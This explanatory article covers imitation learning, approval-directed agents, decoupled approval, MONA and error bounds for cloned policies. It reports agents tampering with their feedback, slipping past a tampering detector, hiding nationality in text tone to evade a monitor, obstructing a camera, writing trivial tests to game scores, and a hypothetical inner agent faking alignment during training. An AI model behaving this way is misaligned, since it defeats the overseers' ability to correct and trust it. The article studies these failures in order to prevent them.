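# Teaching an agent the right decision from labelled examples and similar cases, and where this stops working

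## What it means to teach a decision by example

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from examples of good decisions. A teacher, usually a person, supplies the examples, each of which pairs a situation with the right action. Engineers have trained road-following vehicles, robots and software assistants this way, mostly for tasks where good behaviour is easier to show than to write down. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. In related methods, the teacher gives a score, chooses between two actions, or points to an earlier case that the new one resembles. With all these methods, the system will meet situations that the examples don't cover.

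### Agents, situations and policies

An agent is a system that observes a situation, acts, and then meets a new situation that depends on what it did. Textbooks usually call a situation a "state". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines a state as a snapshot of all the information the agent needs to choose an action. For a robot arm, that might be joint angles and velocities. For agents built on language models, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts web pages, tool outputs and written descriptions as states, and clicks, tool calls and text as actions.

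One example is an office assistant, a language model that handles email for a small firm. Its situation consists of the newest message, the earlier thread and the files it can open. Its actions include replying, forwarding, sending a file, deleting something and asking the manager. Most messages are routine, but occasionally an angry client writes, or someone asks for a confidential file or tells the assistant to delete records.

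A policy is the rule that maps a situation to an action. It is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in one run. If a run is a working day and the assistant deals with forty messages, T is 40. Earlier decisions affect later situations, so a curt reply at ten o'clock changes what arrives at eleven. This differs from sorting photographs, where mislabelling one has no effect on the next.

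### Four forms of label

A decision label is information from a teacher about one decision. Suppose a client writes that the invoice is wrong for the third time and threatens to leave. The teacher can label this situation with the action an expert would take, which is to check the invoice, apologise and offer a call today. A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the job for a whole run, so every situation in it is labelled with the expert's action.

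Alternatively, the assistant proposes a reply and the teacher scores it. A draft that apologises but skips the invoice might get 4 out of 10. This score is an approval label if the teacher gives it without waiting to see whether the client stays. The score doesn't show what a 10 would have looked like. A teacher who finds it hard to score a draft can instead pick the better of two, although both may be poor.

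*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a rating as a number, from 1 to 10 in its experiments, and a comparison as a judgement of "better", "worse" or "equal" on a pair. Both apply to stretches of behaviour, so the teacher doesn't have to mark every step. A decision label applies the same idea to a single act. This is less common in practice, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), some early researchers compared individual actions.

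The remaining form of label need not mention an action. The teacher points to a case, meaning a past situation stored with the decision that people judged right in it, and says that the new message is like that one. If the firm settled a double-charging dispute last spring by refunding first and investigating afterwards, the assistant does the same now. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) built a procedure of this kind for tasks such as moderating online comments. A program retrieves past cases, a person or a language model marks each one "precedent" or "doesn't apply", and the precedents determine the new decision. "Doesn't apply" means only that the argument for the old decision doesn't cover the new case, so it doesn't count in favour of the opposite decision.

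Resemblance labels can also be relative, answering questions such as "Is x closer to y than to z?" *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) reports that researchers consider such answers more accurate than ratings of likeness on a scale, because comparing two distances is easier than using an unanchored scale consistently. The answers can train a similarity measure, a rule that scores how alike two situations are. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) describes a model that learns from such answers and ordinary labels together, with equal weight on each.

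### The supervised objective

With expert actions as labels, training is a matter of fitting. The engineer picks a loss, a number that grows as the policy's output moves away from the labelled action, and searches for the policy with the smallest average loss over the labelled examples. Where the actions form a list, the standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. For M labelled examples the quantity to minimise is

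average loss = −(1/M) Σ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the j-th situation and aⱼ the expert's action in it. The loss on one example is zero when the policy gives the expert's action probability 1, and it climbs without limit as that probability nears 0. Here is the calculation for a half-trained assistant and three labelled emails.

| Email | Expert's action | Policy's probability for it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
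| Outsider asks for a confidential file | Decline and tell the manager | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Angry client disputes an invoice | Check it, apologise, offer a call | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Unknown sender says to delete records | Keep them and ask the manager | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The average is 0.74, and most of it comes from the deletion email. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average. Suppose that after some steps the three probabilities are 0.85, 0.6 and 0.7, which gives an average of 0.34. The assistant has become slightly worse at protecting the confidential file, even though the average has fallen by more than half. The formula also gives every email the same weight, so an irreversible deletion counts the same as a clumsy apology unless the engineer gives the deletion more weight.

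The sum includes only emails that somebody has labelled, and labelling takes an expert's time. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, using patterns in the unlabelled examples to learn more from the same labels. The firm might pay an expert to label 300 emails, then train the assistant on those and 300,000 unlabelled ones.

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of a policy from demonstrations alone. With language models, the same procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning, which means further training to reproduce example responses. An early example is Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN*, which describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a coarse camera image and laser range readings and chose among 45 steering settings. Its labels came from a program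 rather than a driver. Pomerleau's program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and paired each with the turn that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new artificial scenes, the trained network came within two settings of the correct turn about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather. A follow-up paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a version trained on a person's driving in under five minutes.

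### Judging the act on what is known then

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from rewards rather than labelled examples. It tries actions, the environment returns numerical rewards, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over the run. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes a common form of this training for language agents, in which the reward comes only at the end of each run. The office assistant might receive a reward of 1 if the client renews the contract in December and 0 otherwise. By then it has sent the client forty messages, and the single reward does not distinguish the good ones from the bad.

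Supervised fine-tuning gives a training signal at every step, but it requires demonstrations. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) says that good demonstrations are expensive and that synthetic ones carry over the gaps and biases of the model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need step-by-step demonstrations, but it does need a result that can be checked. In late 2025, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that many websites don't provide one. For example, a form may appear to go through with no sign of whether each field was right. They gave this as a reason why most language agents of the time learned from expert data.

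A decision label judges an act by what is known when the agent acts. It takes account of foreseeable consequences but not of what happened afterwards. An engineer can feed approval scores into a reinforcement learning program, so labels differ from rewards for outcomes in what they measure, not in whether they are numbers. Suppose the assistant sends a client's own file to the address the client has used for years, and it later emerges that a thief had taken over the account that morning. If nothing in the thread hinted at the theft, the right label is still "good". If the assistant deletes records because a stranger told it to, the label is "bad" even if nobody ever needs those records.

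Baron and Hershey (1988) argued that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. They also distinguished information that only the decision maker has, information that only the judge has, and information that both have. A teacher who labels the assistant's decisions a week later is in the judge's position, and has to set aside the many things the assistant didn't know when it decided.

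People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, told 692 participants about a man with a heart condition and an operation that kills 8% of those who have it. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, but all got the same information about what was known beforehand. Participants rated the decision to operate 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among those who said that outcomes should not count. So approval labels that a teacher gives after seeing results partly measure the outcome, whatever instructions the teacher was given. Hiding the outcome from the teacher, or collecting the label before the outcome occurs, removes this source of error.

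### Drift, changed settings and unsettled cases

A situation can be new to an agent in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

Drift occurs when an agent's own errors carry it into situations the expert never visited. For example, the assistant might reply to the angry client and quote the wrong invoice number. The client then mocks the mistake, copies in a lawyer and demands an explanation. The demonstrations contain no such message, because the expert never quoted the wrong number. Santana describes how an unfamiliar situation makes a further error more likely, which leads to a still less familiar situation, so that small errors can build up over many steps. Pomerleau had already seen the problem in 1988, and wrote that a network learning from a human driver needs examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. One remedy is dataset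 aggregation, or DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reached, and the engineer retrains the learner on everything gathered so far.

In a changed setting, the task or the surroundings differ from those in the training examples, even if the agent has made no mistake. Suppose that in the firm where the assistant learned, every deletion request from an internal address was routine tidying. The firm then sells the assistant's services to a company facing a lawsuit, where the same request may amount to destroying evidence. A policy that had learned to delete whenever the request came from an internal address would have matched the expert perfectly until then. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) argues more generally that a cloned policy can predict very well in its training domain and still be brittle elsewhere, because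 it relies on correlations that may not hold there.

Researchers often use "covariate shift" or "distribution shift" for both drift and changed settings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists covariate shift among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes the classical problem of compounding error from arbitrary changes in how the environment works between training and use. For the second problem, it studies a learner that has labelled demonstrations from the old setting, unlabelled runs from the new one, and the option of stopping. The distinction matters in practice because an expert who corrects the assistant's own mistakes at the first firm helps with drift there but may teach it nothing about lawsuits.

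In an unsettled case, people don't agree on a verdict that could serve as a label. For example, while checking the disputed invoice, the assistant might open a confidential file and find signs that a colleague has overcharged this client for two years. It could tell the client, tell the manager, or answer only the question about the invoice. Five experienced office managers might give three different answers, each with a decent reason.

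Courts regularly face new disputes that several readings of the precedents fit equally well. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) describes how judges then choose by considerations such as justice or policy. Caputo also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that regulating the future is hard because we are relatively ignorant of the facts to come and our aims are relatively indeterminate. Although more demonstrations can reduce our ignorance of the facts, they cannot supply an aim that people have not yet formed.

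Disagreement of this sort is different from a choice between two good options. Pomerleau's network did badly at forks in the road, where it could favour two widely different directions at once and swing between them. The fault was in how the network turned two acceptable answers into one action, not in any disagreement among drivers.

An email can be new in more than one way. For example, the assistant might open the overcharging file only because it made an earlier error, which would make the situation both drift and an unsettled case.

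### What the evidence can show

Evidence on this topic comes in several kinds, including arguments and proofs. An argument can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, or that a method has a gap, but not how often that gap will lead an assistant to make a mistake. A proof covers every agent that meets its conditions, including agents nobody has built, but often nobody has checked whether a particular email assistant meets them.

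Experimental results depend heavily on what the experimenter measured. Agreement with the expert on stored examples is easy to test, but users care about whether the agent succeeds when it acts for itself, and *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee this. Pomerleau reported both measures. The 90% figure comes from single images and the 400 metres from driving, though the drive covered only one path in good weather. Metz and colleagues used simulated teachers, generating feedback from programs that had access to the true reward. This allowed large, repeatable comparisons but leaves open how tired or biased people would have labelled the same behaviour.

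Studies of human judges fill in part of that by measuring how far labels depend on irrelevant things, such as knowing the outcome. They do not show what an agent would learn from the labels, and a verdict most judges agree on can still be wrong. Records of systems in use contain odd requests that no experimenter thought of, from people with something at stake. But a year's log of the assistant's actions would show what it did with each deletion request and seldom what it should have done, so an unnoticed mistake would look the same as a success.

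## Arguments for and against judging an agent's acts one at a time

In December 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that takes whichever action a person would rate most highly. In most work on AI safety at the time, researchers assumed that powerful systems would pursue goals, and studied how to give them goals acceptable to people. In Christiano's design, the agent uses predicted approval labels to make each decision.

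### Approval-directed agents

Christiano called the agent Arthur and the person, or overseer, Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, for example for a few hours. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate:

π(s) = argmaxₐ E[V(s, a)].

Here V(s, a) is Hugh's considered rating of action a in situation s, E[…] is Arthur's estimate of that rating, and argmax gives the action with the largest estimate. Hugh can rate a sample of actions, and a model trained on those ratings can predict his ratings of the others.

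Suppose the office assistant is choosing among three responses to the angry client. It predicts a rating of 0.9 for checking the invoice and apologising, 0.5 for a bare apology and 0.1 for silence, so it checks the invoice and apologises. It does not separately calculate whether the client will renew, so renewal matters only if Hugh would take it into account.

An engineer who gives an agent a goal has to say how good each possible outcome is, including distant outcomes that nobody has thought about. Christiano argued that rating an act is far less demanding, because the overseer only needs to know what the agent knows. In his example, the agent chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh, the overseer, can rate the choice by working out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the agent's evidence, without having to find the diamond himself.

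Christiano also expected design mistakes to do less damage when an agent's acts are judged one at a time. If Hugh is apathetic and rates Arthur's actions superficially, Arthur does slapdash work, and somebody notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem, since people who noticed it would change the goal.

The scale of the ratings matters, though. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Now suppose Hugh rates the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because a short delay does little harm. The detour's expected rating rises to just over 0.995, so Arthur takes it. Hugh could also avoid the problem by rating each action by what Arthur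 knew.

### Act-based agents and the argument from robustness

Christiano later used the name "act-based agents" for approval-directed agents and two related kinds, imitation learners and narrow value learners. Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take. Narrow value learners serve the user's short-term preferences, such as getting an invoice corrected today. All three work from what people want done now, without a theory of what they ultimately want.

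Christiano argued that agents judged one act at a time can tolerate large errors. Even an agent with a vague grasp of people can guess that the user would not approve of being killed, would not do it themselves and does not want it as a means to something else. He pictured the right behaviour as the bottom of a wide crater. An assistant that starts anywhere inside the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, and the user's corrections will move it towards the bottom.

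This argument is persuasive for acts that look terrible however they are described, but less so when the setting has changed and the harmful act looks ordinary. Deleting old records at the company facing a lawsuit looks just as it did at the first firm, so an assistant with a vague understanding of people could easily predict approval. In unsettled cases, the argument depends on whether the assistant can ask. Christiano noted that Hugh can approve of the action "consult Hugh", which helps when Hugh has time and an opinion.

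Approval can handle drift better than demonstrations can. After the assistant has quoted the wrong invoice number, Hugh can judge what it should write next, even though no expert was ever in that position. But the assistant acts on a model's prediction of Hugh's judgement, and that model's training data may include few such messages.

### The costs Christiano concedes

An approval-directed agent has no more foresight than its overseer. In chess, the agent Arthur plays the moves that his overseer Hugh thinks are good, and Hugh may be wrong. Christiano argued that the less able of the two sets the limit, since an act has to look good to both. He concluded that users would need to be roughly as intelligent as their systems.

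His answer was to strengthen the overseer along with the agent. A person judges a simple agent, then judges a stronger one with the simple one's help, and so on. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* calls this programme iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), and distinguishes it from the underlying idea that an agent would not lie because its supervisors would not want it to. The post says this idea "sounds much simpler than it is". IDA works only if each team of person and assistant can judge the next agent. If one team failed, its bad ratings would affect the agents that came after.

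Hugh may also give a high rating to an act he has misunderstood. An agent that searches thousands of actions for the highest predicted rating is more likely to find such an act than one that considers five. Christiano replied that the agent's internal steps could be approval-directed too. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his judgement. But Hugh can misjudge small steps too, so this may only move the errors into the agent's internal steps.

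The same reply has to cover goals that form inside the predictor. Arthur might adopt accurate forecasting of Hugh's ratings as a goal in its internal reasoning, even if its outward behaviour has no goal. If every internal choice also needed approval, the process would never end, because predicting approval takes further choices. Christiano answered that it stops at low-level instructions, which run because a programmer put them there. That suits a program made of readable parts, but the internal steps of an ordinary neural network aren't in a form that Hugh could rate.

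Christiano also acknowledged that very long reflection might change what Hugh cares about, which is one reason to ask for a few hours' thought rather than a thousand years'. Another difficulty is that approval labels are scarcer than data on cause and effect, and he hoped semi-supervised learning would let the agent learn more from the few it has.

### Decoupled approval

An agent that learns from ratings can also raise them by interfering with the rater or the record. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns Christiano's idea into an algorithm that removes the gain from such interference. Suppose the office assistant can edit the spreadsheet in which the manager enters scores, and that doing so adds 100 to the next score. The manager would give an honest reply 8 and the edit 1. If the assistant is trained on the score for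 the action it took, the edit gets 101 and the honest reply 8, so the assistant learns to edit.

Decoupled approval works as follows.

1. The agent draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other. It will carry out the action a, and it will only ask about the query k.
2. It carries out a, which may corrupt the feedback.
3. The overseer rates k. The agent receives δ(s, k) + c, where δ is the true approval and c is the corruption that a caused.
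4. Training changes the policy's parameters by α(δ + c)∇ln π(k | s), where α is a step size and ∇ln π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely.

If the assistant currently edits the spreadsheet half the time, every query gets the same average bonus of 50. A question about editing then scores 51 and a question about the honest reply scores 58. The gap is still 7, and only gaps matter, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and an equal bonus for every action cannot raise them all. In symbols, E[c∇ln π(k | s)] = E[c]·E[∇ln π(k | s)] = 0. The expectation splits into a product because the agent drew a and k independently, and the second factor is always zero.

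The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an act improves only its own rating, as when the assistant persuades the manager that editing the spreadsheet is good housekeeping.

The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or carry. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

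| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, feedback out of reach | 8% | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for policy-gradient training. With Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. Much of the improvement came before decoupling, when the agent learned from approval of single acts. That agent tampered when a block lay on its way to the apples but did not go looking for one. The agent got past the detector in 46% of episodes by learning to shift the blocks a little at a time.

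The approval in these runs came from a program that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment does not show what would have happened with error-prone human raters. Decoupling also makes the rater's job harder, because they have to imagine the results of acts that nobody carries out.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a related method at Google DeepMind. They were concerned with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and especially with hacks where one step sets up another. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise the reward now plus expected later rewards:

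r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where γ is a discount on the future. Their method, MONA, maximises only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the act will be later. The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, and all the foresight comes from the overseer. The forecast must not depend on watching what the act led to.

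Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It can still gain by making its current rating too favourable.

The experiments compared ordinary training with MONA on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program. It was scored on whether the tests were valid and correct, and on the share of them that its program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA led to lower measured scores but better programs.

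In another task the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It made a Welsh teacher's finances sound healthy and those of an otherwise identical English teacher sound doubtful. When the researchers swapped nationalities, the ordinary agent's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

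In the remaining task, an agent on a small grid earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a block going in. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to obstruct the camera and earn the reward twice, while the fully myopic agent pushed in one block as intended.

The loan hack returned when the researchers replaced the forecast they had used as the approval rating with the result a fixed copy of the model got by finishing the task. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy picked it up. This is a reason to collect approval before the outcome, in addition to the bias that Aiyer and colleagues measured.

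MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The method also rules out good ideas that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. *MONA* gives the example of a move in the board game Go that baffled experts when the program AlphaGo played it, but later proved brilliant. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because people could still find and patch their hacks.

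### Many rules fit the same labels

Decoupling and myopia change what an agent gains during training, but they don't determine what it will predict about approval in a situation that nobody has rated. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, argued that labelled examples alone cannot determine this. He was criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

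If each deletion request is described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it came from inside the firm, there are 1,024 kinds of request. There are then 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for assigning "delete" or "keep" to each kind. Each label on a new kind halves the number of rules that still fit, so after 300 such labels 2⁷²⁴ remain, a number with 218 digits. Half of these assign "delete" to any given unlabelled kind. Which rule a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some rules over others. Yudkowsky illustrates this argument with black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, for which there are 2 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible concepts.

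*Magical Categories* illustrates how this could go wrong with a story that Yudkowsky says may not be true. Army researchers train a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classifies every photograph they held back for testing. It then fails at the Pentagon, because the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Similarly, a machine trained on labelled smiles, frowns, cats and boats might count a microscopic model of a smiling face as a smile, because none of the labels rules that out.

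In these examples the setting has changed, but people would agree on the answer if asked. Yudkowsky also discusses Terri Schiavo, an American whose life support was bitterly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there had to consider such a case. The case is unsettled, and better induction from the old labels would not resolve it. Neither kind of example involves an agent's own mistakes, so the argument has little bearing on drift.

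The counting argument applies to every learner, including a child, so it can't show that machines in particular will learn the wrong rule. A machine's chance of learning the right one depends on whether its bias resembles ours. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, gives the example of an ancient Roman, who could learn to pick out horses from a few gestures but would need many lessons to pick out potassium-40. Horses are more complicated than potassium-40, but the Roman's brain already has a short label for them.

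Steiner raises a problem that remains even if the agent has a human-like bias. The rule that best fits a set of human examples is "things these humans would give as examples", including their mistakes. If a realistic plastic strawberry would fool the teachers, the best-fitting rule counts it as a strawberry. When the labels are Hugh's approval ratings, the best-fitting rule is "what Hugh would rate highly", which differs from "what is good" wherever Hugh can be fooled.

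### Armstrong on value generalisation

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, restates the problem for present-day AI. People state their aims in terms such as "human", "money" or "suffering", which belong to a model of the world. When the world changes enough, the model no longer fits and the terms lose their clear meaning. For example, "prevent human suffering" is a clear enough instruction in a hospital, but much less clear when applied to an imperfect computer copy of a person. Value generalisation is the skill of carrying the aim over into a new model.

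Armstrong argues that most known alignment failures, in which AI systems don't act as people intend, are failures of this skill. For example, when an agent tampers with its reward, it gains control of a signal that used to carry information about what people wanted. Armstrong also expects strong optimisers to seek out such situations, because a high score is easiest to get where the score no longer matches the real aim.

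The argument applies directly to approval, because Armstrong doubts that "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human" has a fixed meaning. An overseer can't read everything an AI system knows and must rely on a summary. Somebody has to decide what belongs in that summary, such as whether it should mention the suffering of insects. Pressure is equally hard to define. A warning that your child will die unless you act at once puts great pressure on you, but you would want to hear it if it were true.

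Christiano had said that the overseer only needs to know what the agent knows. Armstrong objects that the agent has to judge what matters in order to pass on this knowledge, and the overseer was supposed to supply that judgement. The office assistant faces a mild version of this problem when it reports the overcharging to the manager. It can open with the two years of false invoices or with the colleague's long service, and the manager's approval may depend on which comes first. But Armstrong grants that some ways of informing people are clearly better than others, so a competent summary may be good enough for everyday email. The objection gets stronger as the agent's work moves further from anything people know.

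Armstrong also claims that alignment can't be divided into simpler problems without generalisation. He bases this on long experience with partial methods, including work on agents that are indifferent to being switched off. Such an agent won't stop anyone from pressing its off-button, but it might melt the button down to make a commemorative coin. These failed attempts are a reason to doubt partial methods, but they don't show that none can work.

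### Closer concepts and broader training sets

One reply is that machines now share most of our concepts. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) says that we can now convey to a computer both what our words mean and what we actually prefer, which we could not do ten years ago. This greatly weakens the 2008 argument in practice. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before it sees any approval labels, so it already has a short label for "smile" or "destroying evidence", much as the Roman had one for horses.

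A judge who shares our concepts can still misapply them when a case is described misleadingly. Armstrong tested Claude Fable 5, a language model released in 2026, with the story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped. Armstrong described the chicken as a small pale fellow, gripped by the neck and too stupid to be human, and the model concluded that the fellow was human. This was a single trial, but an overseer who works from summaries could make the same mistake.

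The second part of *Value generalisation Theory of Change* distinguishes an AI that knows which course of action people would think best from one that follows it. This gap is narrower for an approval-directed agent than for most designs, because the agent chooses its actions by predicting what people would approve of. The engineer still has to make sure that training produces an agent that acts on these predictions, rather than one that could make them if asked but doesn't use them to choose its actions.

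Another reply is to label more kinds of situation. *Broadening the training set for alignment* draws on its author's experience of training a network to recognise forks. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between familiar examples, and a good learner should recognise it. A fork with six tines is outside the range only in its number of tines, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is unfamiliar in several ways. How far a new case is from the examples, and in which ways, matters more than whether it is new.

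The post recommends training on the decisions that people worry about most, each in many different contexts. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the system should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the system could influence the people around it to run the world in ways that nearly everyone would prefer. For the office assistant, the equivalent would be to label deletion requests at firms facing lawsuits before any such firm becomes a client. A related idea is to teach the reasons along with the verdicts.

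Broader training deals with changed settings that somebody has foreseen. It can't supply a verdict that people don't have, as in the post's example of whether a two-tined object is "really" a fork. The post also warns that the training could backfire. If most of a system's training rewards pursuing power, and a little at the end teaches it to call itself a helpful assistant, a system that reasons well may conclude that the label is false. According to the post, little experimental work has tested the proposal directly.

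### The dispute over imitation

Imitation learners are the act-based agents that engineers know best, and critics have argued that even these could be dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against the claim that imitation learners could cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it should not do both of these things.

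Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments, most of which concern the possibility, conceded by Christiano, that a goal could form inside the predictor. One argument, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires choices about what to compute, and that the part of the system making these choices has accurate prediction as its goal and might seize the world's resources to predict better. They answer that this part has only ever observed its choices affecting the computation around it. A model of the world in which its choices affect nothing else fits all its experience and is simpler, so they conclude that it has no reason to look for effects outside that computation.

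Another argument is that an inner agent with its own goal might imitate people faithfully during training, to avoid being changed, and pursue its goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network must then also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the inner agent does nothing useful except pass on that part's answer, so each update should remove a little more of the agent. They say this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

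They also reject the idea that an imitator would shift from "do this as a person would" to "do this in the best possible way" just because the second rule is simpler. People who work hard at something don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed, so the simpler rule fits the data badly.

After these rebuttals, each critic has to explain why training would produce and preserve the dangerous part. The opening argument is weaker in a changed setting. Nobody has ever had the option of total control, so there are no examples of what people do with it, and some people might well take that option. The conclusion is also narrow, because an imitator that never threatens humanity could still destroy a client's evidence.

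Engineers usually train an imitator further with reinforcement learning, and add a penalty for moving away from the original imitator, called the base policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this penalty gives poor protection. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has little evidence of what a person would do, so it gives some probability to many odd actions. The usual penalty for taking an action with certainty is ln(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability for that action. The penalty is 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand action and only 13.8 for a one-in-a-million action, so a large enough reward outweighs either. Cohen and colleagues propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

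The case for imitation also depends on the imitator behaving very much like a person. Actual imitators can drift from human behaviour, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how far an agent can drift over a run of T decisions.

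## Proofs about how errors grow when an agent copies an expert

Computer scientists have proved limits on how much worse an imitator can do than its expert over T decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the limit for behaviour cloning grows with the square of T. Researchers later proved slower growth under some conditions and much faster growth under others. The rate depends on whether the agent chooses from a list or sets a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, how consistent the expert is, and which situations the labels cover.

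### How one mistake leads to others

Give each decision a cost between 0 and 1, and write J(π) for the expected total cost of a run under policy π. Let ε be the cloned policy's error rate on the expert's situations, meaning the chance that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps of the expert's runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

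J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where π* is the expert's policy.

The proof compares an agent and an expert that start in the same situation and have the same luck. They follow the same path until the agent's first mistake, so until then the agent meets only situations that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most the agent's error rate at step t in the expert's runs. These rates add up to Tε, so the chance of any mistake in the run is at most Tε. After a mistake, the agent may be in a situation without labels, where training has put no limit on its errors. In the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. The agent's expected loss therefore exceeds the expert's by at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

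For ε = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is 25. A policy can reach it by erring half the time on the first step and never again on the expert's path, which still averages to a 1% error rate over 50 steps. Half of its runs go wrong immediately and cost 50 each, so the average cost is 25 if the expert's own cost is zero. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, later mistakes leave fewer steps on which to incur cost, and the same argument gives at most εT(T + 1)/2, or 12.75.

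Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose the office assistant has to mark each message in a thread as coming from the client or the firm, and the two sides strictly alternate. It works out each mark from its own previous mark and slips 1% of the time. One slip makes every later mark wrong until another slip reverses it. The chance that message t has the wrong mark is (1 − 0.98ᵗ)/2, which reaches 32% by message 50. Adding up these chances gives a formula that the computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for a sequence-prediction task:

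expected mistakes = T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

This comes to about 9.4 mistakes for T = 50. An agent that errs 1% of the time in the situations it reaches itself makes only Tε = 0.5 mistakes.

| Decisions in a run (T) | Bound T²ε | Kääriäinen's example | 1% error rate on the agent's own situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
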